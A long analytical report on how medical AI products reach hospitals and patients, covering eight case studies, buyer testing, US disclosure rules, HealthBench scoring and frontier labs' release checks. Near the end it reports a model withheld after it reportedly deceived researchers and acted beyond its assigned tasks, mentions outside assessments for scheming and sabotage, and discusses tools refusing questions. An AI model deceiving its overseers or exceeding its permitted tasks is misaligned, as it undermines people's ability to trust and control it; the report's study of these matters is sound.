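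Evidence that AI companies want to expand into many fields for its own sake comes mainly from outsiders. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst argues that Anthropic needs to win business customers quickly, expand into more of their work and make it costly for them to switch. MedCity News reports that Anthropic has pursued health care business as it tries to earn money from more than coding tools. Lloyd Price, an adviser on health-technology mergers, said in Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix* (2026) that moving into life sciences helps AI companies diversify their revenue and is also "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play".

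Anthropic may have made the second argument itself. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans Healthcare Push to Improve AI Image Before IPO* (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal story, based on unnamed sources, that the company told potential investors its health and biology work would improve public sentiment about AI. But in a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea of a "glitzy marketing campaign" and wrote that most people find the promise that AI will cure cancer deceptive. The two accounts are compatible if Anthropic expects real cures to improve its reputation. That aim would also give the company a reason to be careful, because one widely reported death after a chatbot's bad advice could undo much of the benefit.

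Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated public purpose, the responsible development of AI. This legally allows its directors to delay a product for testing but doesn't require them to. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentator's close reading of the filing, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic still has $131 billion of the $141 billion it has raised. The company can therefore pay for any clinical trial, but running one would take time.

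Anthropic has said publicly that competition affects how cautious it can be. In February 2026 it removed from its safety policy a commitment to pause development under certain conditions. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments…if competitors are blazing ahead". This is the reasoning of the race model, but it concerned the most dangerous AI models, not health products, where a company would lose much less by delaying.

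A company preparing to go public may still restrict a release. In September, Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that OpenAI, which was planning to go public, would at first give only trusted testers access to the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model.

OpenAI's hospital launch also shows how a vendor can apply evidence from one setting to another. The company cited the Penda study as early evidence that AI can improve the quality of care when it has safeguards and clinicians oversee it. But Penda's tool used an older model and was adapted to Kenyan clinics, while the new products ran on GPT-5.2 models. OpenAI did have other evidence, including rounds of testing in which doctors tried to provoke bad answers, and it warned that its benchmark scores were not percentages of correct answers. None of this evidence measured how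 the new products affected patients in the hospitals adopting them, which included Memorial Sloan Kettering, whose doctors had trained Watson for Oncology.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | Who pushed for its use | What they claimed | What they had tested | Sign of commercial pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | IBM | Ranked treatments with supporting evidence | Agreement with doctors, mostly at paying customers | IBM's falling revenue |
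| Epic sepsis model | Epic | An AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 | Epic's own tests | Payments to hospitals that adopted its algorithms |
| Whisper in Nabla's scribe | Nabla | The best speech recognition for medical visits | Short dictated sentences, and later its own reviews of notes | A free model gave it a cheap start |
| Pieces | Pieces | Under 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 summaries | Its own checks, behind an AI filter | The error rate appeared in its advertising |
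| Ontario's scribes | The province and the vendors | "Safe, secure, and vetted" | Two simulated consultations | Points for a presence in Ontario |
| VA chat tools | VA's leaders | Useful for office work | No required test on clinical notes | None documented |
| ChatGPT Health | OpenAI | Helps people understand their health, but not for diagnosis | HealthBench and doctors' reviews | Rivals entering the same market |
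| AI Consult | Penda, with OpenAI's help | A check on clinicians' work | An audit of 100 replies, then a randomised comparison | OpenAI's interest in a good result |

In most of these cases, people used the product before anyone had good evidence of how well it did the task. There is much less evidence about the vendors' motives. IBM's revenue figures and Epic's payments show that both companies stood to gain from adoption, but no document in any of the cases shows a vendor deciding against a test because the result might hurt sales.

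The best evidence on motive comes from the VA, where inspectors could read internal messages. They described pressure from within the government but none from a vendor. If investigators could read internal messages at IBM or Epic, they might find clear proof of commercial pressure, or they might find mostly that people believed their product worked.

Another limit is that most of the cases are well known because something went wrong. A vendor that quietly tested a product, found a fault and dropped it would leave little public record, so eight cases cannot show how often commercial pressure leads to an early launch. Penda and Google do provide the comparison the argument needs, since testing did not delay sales for either. But both also had other reasons to test, which could explain their choice just as well.

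### Demand from clinicians and patients

Vendors often say that they are responding to demand, and there is good evidence that they are. OpenAI counted about 30% more people asking ChatGPT about health each week in July than in January, although most of them did not yet have access to the new health features. According to Health Tech World's *Microsoft unveils AI health assistant* (2026), Microsoft says health is the most common topic on its Copilot mobile app. These figures all come from the vendors, but people who are worried about a test result look for answers without needing to be persuaded.

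Clinicians also want the tools. OpenAI cites the American Medical Association as reporting that physicians' use of AI nearly doubled in a year, and argues that many bring their own tools because their employers adopt AI too slowly. That argument helps OpenAI sell an official product, but the VA's experience with office chatbots supports it.

Demand explains why people use an untested product, but not why the vendor has not tested it, since the vendor could run a trial before selling it. When hospitals are eager to buy, strong demand can make testing less attractive because the vendor loses more sales for each week it waits. Demand therefore adds to commercial pressure and is not really an alternative explanation.

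### Weak purchasing and government policy

Rigshospitalet and Supply Ontario both found serious errors before they made their decisions, though Ontario's scoring gave accuracy little weight. Both therefore had some way to judge quality, unlike buyers in Akerlof's market, where better purchasing would not have helped.

Buyers may judge products on what is easiest to check. Anthropic described its products for health organisations as "HIPAA-ready", meaning ready for use under the US medical privacy law, and OpenAI offered hospitals audit logs, control over encryption keys and a privacy contract. A hospital's lawyers can confirm such terms in an afternoon, but confirming that a model seldom omits an allergy takes longer. Vendors therefore compete on privacy and price, which buyers can compare, and have less reason to compete on clinical accuracy.

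Large hospitals are better able to try out AI before they adopt a general product. Boston Children's Hospital first worked with a custom tool built on OpenAI's models. In OpenAI's announcement, the hospital's chief innovation officer said this had let it "prove value in a secure environment" before it moved to the general product, but he did not say what the hospital had measured.

Government policy is the main explanation for the VA case and an important one for Ontario. Both governments wanted staff or doctors to adopt AI quickly, and Ontario's scoring also favoured local companies. Policy cannot explain why IBM sold Watson on five continents or why Epic built its model into software for hundreds of hospitals.

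### Gaps in regulation and honest overconfidence

Gaps in regulation made almost all of these launches possible by allowing vendors to skip testing. But Penda tested AI Consult even though no regulator required it to, so something else, such as money or confidence, must explain why some vendors chose not to test.

Overconfidence is the hardest explanation to separate from commercial pressure. Andrew Norden no longer had a job at IBM to protect when he compared Watson to a parachute in an interview, and he seems to have meant it. People who have spent years on a product and seen it do well on the cases they gave it can sincerely believe that a trial would waste time.

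The two explanations predict different behaviour when a test is easy to run. A confident vendor should welcome the test because it expects to pass, while a vendor that fears the result should avoid it. IBM did not take up Rigshospitalet's proposal for a second test, which counts slightly against confidence as the full explanation, though IBM may have had other priorities. The internal documents of 2018 are stronger evidence against it, because they described unsafe recommendations while IBM was still selling the product. Nabla behaved more like a confident vendor when it published a test of its own model within days of the criticism of Whisper.

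Commercial pressure can also make a company overconfident in its product. The company tends to promote managers who believe in the product, and its sales staff hear mostly from customers who bought it. Bad results can then go unnoticed without anyone hiding them, because staff don't think to look for them.

### The benefits lost by waiting

Delaying a product to test it can also harm patients. If Penda's first results held, its clinicians would make thousands more diagnostic errors each year without AI Consult, although the later trial did not show a benefit to patients' health. People who cannot see a doctor may gain the most from an imperfect chatbot, because their alternative is a search engine or nothing.

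Some benefits are also easy to measure without a trial. The American Hospital Association's *Amazon Introduces Agentic AI for Health Care Providers* (2026) describes a health system with 3.2 million patient interactions a year that saves one minute per call with Amazon Connect Health and has moved 630 hours of work a week from checking callers' identities to helping them. That figure is plausible if about 60% of the interactions are calls of this kind. A year-long trial of identity checks would waste a lot of staff time to prevent mostly harmless errors.

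How much patients lose by waiting depends on how bad a hidden fault could be. Suppose a tool has a 70% chance of working and preventing 200 serious errors a year, and a 30% chance of having a fault that causes 400. Releasing it everywhere prevents 20 errors a year on average (0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 400), so an early release looks better than none. But if a one-year test can detect the fault, patients do much better when somebody runs it. The table gives the average number of errors prevented over five years, assuming that nobody notices the fault without a test and that the vendor withdraws a faulty tool after testing.

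| Harm if the tool is faulty | Release everywhere, no test | Test for a year, then release | Release to half for a year and compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 errors a year | 100 | 560 | 570 |
| 50 errors a year | 625 | 560 | 623 |

Releasing the riskier tool without a test gives up most of the possible benefit, while waiting a year to test the safer one does patients more harm than the test prevents. Releasing the tool to half the clinicians and comparing the results works well in both cases, and Penda did roughly this.

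This is the best argument for early release, but it applies only when somebody compares the results. Epic's sepsis model was in use for about three years before the Michigan team published its test. Hospitals had plenty of experience with the model by then, but nobody outside Epic had used that experience to measure how many patients the model missed.

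## Which checks found the problems, and when

A buyer or regulator can check a product before committing to it, during the purchase, after people start using it, or after a public complaint. In the eight cases, checks found most of the problems after people had started using the product. The table counts time from the product's release or first sale.

| Case | Check that found the problem | Who ran it | Time since release | What changed |
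|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson for Oncology | 31 virtual patients, before purchase | Rigshospitalet | About 3 years | The hospital did not buy it, but IBM kept selling it elsewhere |
| Epic sepsis model | Scores compared with old records | University of Michigan researchers | About 3 years | Epic replaced the model some 18 months later |
| Whisper | Transcripts compared with audio | Academic researchers | 7 months to the first test, 2 years to wide publicity | OpenAI improved the model, and Nabla tested its own version |
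| Pieces | Investigation of an advertised error rate | Texas Attorney General | About 20 months | New disclosure duties, no penalty |
| Ontario's scribes | Two simulated consultations, during the purchase | Supply Ontario's evaluators | Before approval | Very little: 20 vendors whose notes had errors won approval |
| VA chat tools | Review of policies and internal messages | VA's inspector general | 6 months after Copilot Chat opened to all staff | VA promised new rules by April 2027 |
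| ChatGPT Health | 960 responses to written cases | Mount Sinai researchers | 2 days to the first test, about 6 weeks to publication | OpenAI moved to newer models and reported improvements |
| AI Consult | Monitoring of live use | Penda | Weeks after the second version | Penda fixed the faults and coached its staff |

Only Rigshospitalet both found serious faults before buying and turned the product down. Ontario's evaluators also found problems before the purchase, but other criteria in the scoring outweighed them. Texas and the VA's inspectors found that evidence was missing, rather than that output was faulty, so neither can say how often the products made mistakes.

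Public complaints made vendors recheck their products, though sometimes narrowly. Nabla's published test, for example, covered only recordings where an older version of Whisper had failed.

### What the successful checks had in common

In Copenhagen, Michigan and Ontario, the testers chose the cases and compared the output with something the vendor did not control, such as a recording or a patient's later diagnosis. Self-attestation involves no such comparison. Ontario's approved vendors had all attested that their scribes wrote comprehensive notes, but most of the scribes left out important details in testing. OpenAI's warning about Whisper described the fault correctly, but companies built medical products on the model anyway.

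The record of known failures exaggerates this pattern, however, because a vendor that finds a fault before release can fix it quietly. Faults that nobody looked for are missing from the record. Suppose 100 hospital products have a serious fault and outside researchers test ten. Even if every test finds the fault, the public record will contain ten failures, all found by outsiders, and nothing about the other 90.

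Both Epic and outside researchers tested Epic's sepsis models, so their results can be compared more fairly. Epic's accuracy figures for the first version were well above Michigan's, but its figures for the second were close to what outside researchers found. By then the company had good reason to expect that outsiders would check. Vendors' figures can therefore be accurate, but a buyer needs a second measurement to know which ones are.

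Tests by buyers and outsiders can also mislead. Manipal tested Watson on its own patients but measured only agreement with its doctors. Mount Sinai's 52% figure for ChatGPT Health was based on two emergencies.

### What a buyer can do

The cases suggest seven practices, none of which is enough alone.

| Practice | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Silent trial on local patients | Staff time and technical work before anyone benefits | Does not show how staff will react to the output |
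| Minimum score for accuracy | Fewer vendors to choose from | Only as good as the test behind the score |
| Live demonstration | Evaluators' time with each vendor | Few cases, which the vendor may have rehearsed |
| Right to publish test results | The vendor may want a higher price or refuse | Hospitals may not publish results that embarrass them |
| Kept source recordings | Consent, storage and privacy risks | Patients who consent may not be typical |
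| Labels on AI-written text | Changes to the records software | Staff must label pasted text themselves |
| Retest after each update | Repeated staff time, and advance notice from the vendor | A small test misses rare faults |

The size of a silent trial depends on how many patients turn out to have the condition. For a tool that detects a share p of cases, the number of ill patients needed for a given margin of error, at 95% confidence, is roughly:

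cases needed = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

If the tool catches about half of sepsis cases, a hospital needs 96 patients with sepsis to measure that share to within 10 percentage points. At Michigan's sepsis rate of 7% of stays, that takes about 1,400 stays, which a hospital with 10,000 admissions a year would see in about seven weeks.

A hospital can retest each new version of the product on the same set of cases. If an update breaks the product in 2% of cases, a set of 31, the size of the Danish test, has a 47% chance of including at least one of those failures (1 − 0.98³¹). A set of 200 has a 98% chance. The hospital should not show the vendor the cases, because the vendor could tune the product to them.

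The right to publish matters because one hospital's test can help every other customer. Suppose a good test costs $100,000 and is worth $20,000 to each of the 300 hospitals that use a product. No hospital would pay for it alone, although it would be worth $6 million to them together. Publishing the results lets the other hospitals benefit, but the hospital that ran the test still pays for all of it, so hospitals also need a way to share the cost.

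Medicare's WISeR pilot shows why it helps to record both what an AI tool produced and what people decided. The pilot uses AI to help Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, decide in advance whether to approve certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them, according to Nonalgorithmic's essay on hospital AI, *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). The clinicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Some of that gap may be intended, since a cautious system should pass doubtful cases to a person. The public can now question the gap because Medicare kept both sets of decisions and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the records. The VA could not produce such a figure for notes its staff wrote with chat tools, because nobody labelled them.

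### How many hospitals test

The best national figures on local testing come from a 2024 survey of US hospitals. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 71% used predictive AI, such as sepsis alerts, in their records software. Of those hospitals, 82% had tested at least some of their models for accuracy on local data, and 71% had tested all or most. 57% had tested all or most for bias, and 58% had monitored all or most after introduction.

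The averages hide a wide gap between kinds of hospital:

| Hospitals using predictive AI | Tested all or most models for accuracy, 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent | 44% | 41% |
| Using the market-leading records vendor | 69% | 80% |
| Using another records vendor | 53% | 52% |

These figures are probably too high. Hospitals reported on themselves, only about half of those surveyed replied, and the survey did not cover the quality of the tests. A hospital could also count a test on data from elsewhere in its health system, although the performance of Epic's sepsis model has varied between hospitals.

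Money partly explains the gap. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*, which covers an earlier study of the 2023 data, reports that hospitals were more likely to test if they had higher profit margins or had built their own tools instead of using their records vendor's. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, where the lead researcher works, also cites technical expertise as a factor. The hospitals that rely most on their vendors' claims are therefore often the least able to check them.

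Small hospitals would struggle to test even with more money, because they don't see enough patients. Suppose a rural hospital with fewer than 25 beds admits 500 people a year and 3% of them have sepsis. It would need more than six years to collect the 96 cases for the silent trial described above, and Epic would probably have replaced the model by then. Twenty such hospitals could collect them in about four months by pooling their data, though the pooled result could hide a failure at one of them.

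The survey's questions on testing covered only predictive models, and hospitals have since adopted generative AI much faster. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. AI scribes were the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. The study did not measure testing, so it is unclear how many of these hospitals have compared a scribe's notes with a recording.

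### Guidance and shared laboratories

Outside testing could help small hospitals. Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024) reported that the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems, technology companies and patient advocates, was planning a network of "assurance labs" to validate products and track their performance. A lab could divide the cost of a test among hundreds of customers. But it would still need data from hospitals like those it serves, and buyers would want to know how much influence the coalition's technology companies had over the tests.

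The coalition then worked with the Joint Commission, the main accreditor of US hospitals, on guidance for the responsible use of AI, issued in 2025. In June 2026 the Joint Commission added a certification for health-care organisations. According to HIT Consultant, the standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias reduction, safety monitoring and validation, and transparency and training.

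The certification assesses how a hospital manages AI, not whether a particular product works. Assessing management is useful because VA and Ontario both failed more in their procedures than in their technology. But certification is voluntary, so the hospitals that apply will tend to be those that already test. If the Joint Commission required local validation for ordinary accreditation, the rule would cover many more hospitals. Small ones would need shared testing to meet it.

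### The US disclosure rule and its repeal

Since January 2025, a federal rule known as HTI-1 has required vendors of certified health records software to give users 31 pieces of information, often called a model card, about each predictive tool they supply with it. These include who funded the tool, its intended use, how the vendor validated it and how well it performed. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses and descriptions of the training and test data. Certified software supports care at more than 96% of US hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

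The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which wrote the rule, finalised its repeal on 26 October 2026. Vendors must still comply until the repeal takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The repeal is part of a wider rule, HTI-5, which also ends vendors' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. That change ends federal audits of how vendors monitor drift, the loss of accuracy as patients or medical practice change, according to Pennic's (2026) *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

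ONC argued for the repeal on the grounds that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and anti-discrimination rules. Nonalgorithmic agrees that clinicians rarely opened the cards but notes that a large majority of public comments opposed the repeal. Some commenters explained that the cards' real readers were the hospital committees that buy and oversee AI. *Appendix C — ONC HTI-1*, part of a guide to hospital AI governance, supports them: its checklist for new clinical tools requires the vendor's disclosures. FDA review is a weak substitute for the cards because much decision-support software is exempt from it.

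Under the rule, vendors wrote the disclosures themselves, so a misleading accuracy figure could still appear in them. The rule covered predictive tools supplied as part of certified software (Covington, 2026), so it would not have applied to a doctor pasting notes into a general chatbot. It mainly helped buyers decide what to test. For example, a hospital that knew Epic had identified sepsis from billing records would have had a reason to retest the model against clinical criteria.

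From 28 December, a hospital that wants this information will have to ask for it in its contract, and Nonalgorithmic recommends asking again at every model update. A large health system can probably insist on that, but a 25-bed hospital usually has to accept the vendor's standard terms. The repeal will therefore do the most harm to hospitals whose local testing is already the weakest.

### Whether a medical label is assurance

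A buyer who cannot test products might reasonably prefer one made for medicine to a general chatbot. To see whether medical products perform better, researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York compared three general models with OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, two tools that answer doctors' questions. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) reports the comparison. *Nature Medicine* published a revised version with newer models in 2026.

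Google's Gemini scored 97.4% on 500 licensing-exam questions, OpenEvidence 89.6% and UpToDate 88.4%, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The researchers also used 500 prompts from OpenAI's HealthBench. In a third test, 12 doctors rated answers to 100 questions that NYU Langone's clinicians had asked during their work, using a scale from 1 to 4 and without knowing which system had written each answer.

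| System | HealthBench | Clinicians' real questions (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| Google's AI search summaries | n/a | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The third test exists because of the journal's reviewers, whose reports appear in the study's *Peer Review File*. One objected that the first version had judged systems including OpenAI's own on OpenAI's benchmark, with an OpenAI model as the only grader. The researchers replaced the grader with a panel of three general models and added the doctors' ratings. The reviewer replied that some circularity remained, because the three models were grading themselves and one another, and that the doctors' ratings "should be the primary evidence".

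Reviewers also pointed out that general models might have seen the public test questions during training. The third test avoided this problem because the clinicians' questions had never been public. In that test, however, the researchers queried the general models directly through software but had to use the clinical tools through a web browser, where hidden instructions and length limits may have affected the answers. A reviewer also cited NOHARM, a safety benchmark on which a specialised model narrowly beat the best general one.

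The doctors' ratings are the strongest part of the study, and all 12 doctors ranked the general models above the clinical tools. But they often disagreed on the exact score for an answer, and refusals may have favoured the general models. UpToDate refused 19% of the questions, compared with 1–3% for most of the other systems. If every refusal received the lowest mark, the answers UpToDate did give would have averaged about 3.7, level with the general models. A refusal can be a nuisance or a sensible precaution, depending on the question.

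Second, the clinicians had originally typed these questions into a GPT-based tool, so they may be the kind people ask a general chatbot. iatroX's *OpenEvidence vs ChatGPT and the Frontier Models* reports that OpenEvidence came out ahead on every measure in a later preprint, which used questions doctors had asked OpenEvidence. Each product did better on questions from its own kind of user, as one would expect if the result depends heavily on the choice of questions.

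The study therefore gives good reason to doubt that a medical label guarantees better answers, but it does not validate the general models for clinical use. Although the doctors found no significant difference between the systems in harmful content or hallucinations, 100 questions are too few to detect a rare danger, and nobody measured patient outcomes.

A hospital choosing between such tools could repeat the third test with questions its own staff have asked, taken from more than one source. The NYU study needed 1,800 ratings, which at five minutes each is 150 hours of doctors' time. A hospital comparing only two products would need about 50 hours.

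## What the cases imply for frontier labs' release decisions

A hospital can spend 50 hours of doctors' time comparing two chatbots, but someone at home with chest pain has to rely on testing done beforehand by the lab that built the model, or by outsiders the lab lets in. Frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable general models, already test for severe risks such as help with cyberattacks, and a bad result can stop a release. OpenAI also measures how well its models answer health questions, but when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it named no health score that would have stopped the launch.

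### What OpenAI checks before a release

Labs publish their test results in system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers resistance to misuse, safety for teenagers, health, factual errors and deception, among other subjects. OpenAI's strictest rules come from its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks. According to the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the framework tracks biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement abilities. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also address severe risks.

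Astra reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, so OpenAI needed safeguards even for use by its own staff. OpenAI paused internal work that did not comply and added alignment tests, which check whether a model stays within its instructions and permissions. A bad result could block internal use.

OpenAI describes no such barrier for health. It compares Astra's scores with those of earlier models but gives no minimum score. On 22 September, 19 days after publishing the card, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on its health benchmarks because it had misconfigured the tests. Any lab can make that mistake, but if the launch had depended on those scores, OpenAI would have had to reconsider it.

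Tests for a particular use have sometimes come after launch. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company was still working on better benchmarks for mental and emotional distress when it released GPT-5. People in distress used that version for about two months before OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported that the updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards.

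OpenAI has since made such tests routine. The card for its October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), has sections on HealthBench and a separate mental health benchmark. When OpenAI builds a model for a particular field, it also tests the model in that field. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a life-science model, includes tests in medicinal chemistry and genomics and a section on "trust-based access".

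### How HealthBench scores an answer

HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient or health professional. OpenAI produced them partly by computer generation and partly with human testers who tried to provoke bad answers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Doctors wrote a checklist for each conversation, with 48,562 criteria in all. TechRound reports that each criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty, and that a grader based on GPT-4.1 marks the answers.

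score = (points for criteria met − penalties) / most points available

Suppose a user describes crushing chest pain, and the checklist gives 10 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 5 points each for using plain language, asking how long the pain has lasted and listing possible causes. An answer that does everything except mention the ambulance scores 60% (15 / 25). An answer that only tells the user, in plain language, to call an ambulance also scores 60%, though it is far safer. A penalty for leaving out the ambulance would separate the two scores, so the result depends heavily on the weights the doctors choose. *GAPS* (2025), which introduces a competing benchmark, objects that HealthBench has no formal link between these weights and the strength of the medical evidence.

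An average score can also hide occasional bad answers. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that the worst-case scores of that year's models were about a third lower than their averages. This gap matters in emergencies because a patient may ask only once.

Longer answers tend to score higher because they can meet more criteria, so OpenAI adjusts for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark for clinicians' uses, the adjustment is:

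adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (characters − 2,000) / 500

Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the adjustment for length lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. On the original HealthBench, which has a larger length penalty, GPT-5.5 led Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before the adjustment but trailed it 56.5 to 58.3 afterward. The adjustment is reasonable, but the ranking of two models can depend on how heavily it penalizes length.

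In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) examined the 1,135 criteria of HealthBench Professional. A majority of five AI judges flagged 11% of the criteria for bundling several requirements into one, and 89% of the conversations for having a checklist that lacked something the question called for. The judges often disagreed, so these rates are rough.

Their second experiment gives firmer evidence. If a criterion asks for "at least one of" three warnings, an answer with one warning gets full points. The researchers split each such criterion into equal parts, so one warning out of three earned a third of the points, and regraded the same answers. With one grader, the scores of six models fell by 1.7 to 2.9 points, but their ranking stayed the same. HealthBench Professional is therefore better suited to requiring a new model to beat the old one than to setting a fixed pass mark.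 With a pass mark of 63, a model with Astra's score could pass or fail depending on how the doctors had worded their criteria.

OpenAI considers the original HealthBench close to its "noise ceiling", the point where differences between scores mostly reflect inconsistent marking. It recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress, and says gains on that benchmark have predicted gains in its other internal tests. But it covers clinicians' uses, while most people who ask ChatGPT about health are members of the public.

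Neither benchmark measures what happens after the model answers. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) explains that the model's task is to respond to the user's last message. The score therefore does not show whether the user understood the reply or went to hospital, and it does not cover the rest of the product, such as ChatGPT's crisis banner. OpenAI tests longer conversations with simulated users, but it describes these tests only for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. It could use the same method for asthma.

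OpenAI has also compared its models with doctors. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of doctors rated GPT-5.5 Instant's answers to typical health questions higher than answers written by other doctors, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The panel reviewed 3,500 responses. This is good evidence about the quality of written answers, but doctors do not normally treat patients by writing one chat message. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged this limitation for an earlier comparison.

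### Usage policies and disclaimers

Labs also try to limit medical use through their usage policies. OpenAI's policies of October 2025 bar tailored advice that requires a licence, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 classes health care as a high-risk use and requires a qualified professional to review the output before it reaches consumers. These clauses give a lab grounds to cut off a company that sells unsupervised diagnoses, but they do little for a person who asks a chatbot about a rash. A lab that offers a health feature can hardly treat that question as misuse. OpenAI's warning about Whisper also shows that a written limit may achieve little when nobody enforces it.

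Medical disclaimers have mostly disappeared from AI models' answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked each of a series of models 500 medical questions, three times each. The share of answers with a disclaimer that the model was not a medical professional or was not qualified to give medical advice fell from 26.3% for 2022 to 0.97% for 2025.

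The 2022 figure comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the 2025 figure is the average of four. But the decline also appears within OpenAI's own models. GPT-4 gave a disclaimer in 16.5% of its answers, and GPT-4.5 never did. The researchers queried the models directly through software, so they would have missed any notice that an app displays.

They also did not count advice to see a doctor, which was still very common. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, 2026) describes a July 2025 test of four models on 227 questions from real patients. Of the 908 answers, 97% told the user to consult a professional, and more urgent questions drew more urgent advice. GPT-4o classified the answers, including its own, and its agreement with doctors was only moderate to substantial. Even so, models seem to have largely stopped saying they were not doctors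 while still telling people to see one.

A referral is more useful than a disclaimer because the user can act on it. But three of the four models gave a firm or urgent referral in nearly 90% of their answers, even though a third of the questions were of low urgency. When almost everyone gets a referral, it does little to help seriously ill people recognise that they are in danger. A disclaimer would not have helped much in Mount Sinai's asthma case either, because the patient needed to be told to go immediately instead of within 48 hours.

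### A cancelled launch and outside assessors

OpenAI has shown that it will hold back a model. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October. The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*.

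OpenAI's decision to delay suggests that a lab can postpone a release despite competition, even when it is planning to go public. The delay was short, however, since the company published the system card for GPT-6.2 seven weeks later, on 17 November. None of the reported reasons for the delay concerned medicine, so the decision does not show that OpenAI would hold back a model for giving poor health advice.

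Outside assessors now have much better access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to that of Anthropic's employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

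The Mount Sinai team had no such access and could start only after ChatGPT Health's launch. But the assessors' known work concerns other risks. The plans METR described in August covered autonomous abilities, AI that improves itself, monitoring systems, risk assessments and AI incidents. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes an assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for deception, scheming and sabotage. For GPT-5, OpenAI arranged outside tests of autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and offensive cybersecurity. An expert in these subjects may be unable to judge whether an asthma patient needs an ambulance. A lab could give a teaching hospital similar access to make such judgments.

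### The Federal Trade Commission and state laws

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. The reported subjects could include medical advice but are not specific to it.

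The agency can act against unfair or deceptive practices, so it could challenge a lab's accuracy figure much as Texas challenged Pieces' figure. That power is less useful when a lab publishes no figure, and the agency usually acts after people have used the product.

Some states have passed narrower laws. Since January 2026, California has barred AI products from using titles or phrases that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. In 2025, Illinois barred companies from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides the therapy. Laws like California's may stop people from mistaking a chatbot for a doctor, but they do not require its maker to measure how often the chatbot misses an emergency.

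### People who would ask anyway

The best argument against stricter release rules is that people will ask a general model about health regardless of what its maker advertises. If ChatGPT refused to answer, many would turn to a search engine or a weaker chatbot. Reis cites a survey in which people without regular access to primary care were particularly likely to use chatbots for medical advice, so refusals could harm these people most because they have the fewest alternatives.

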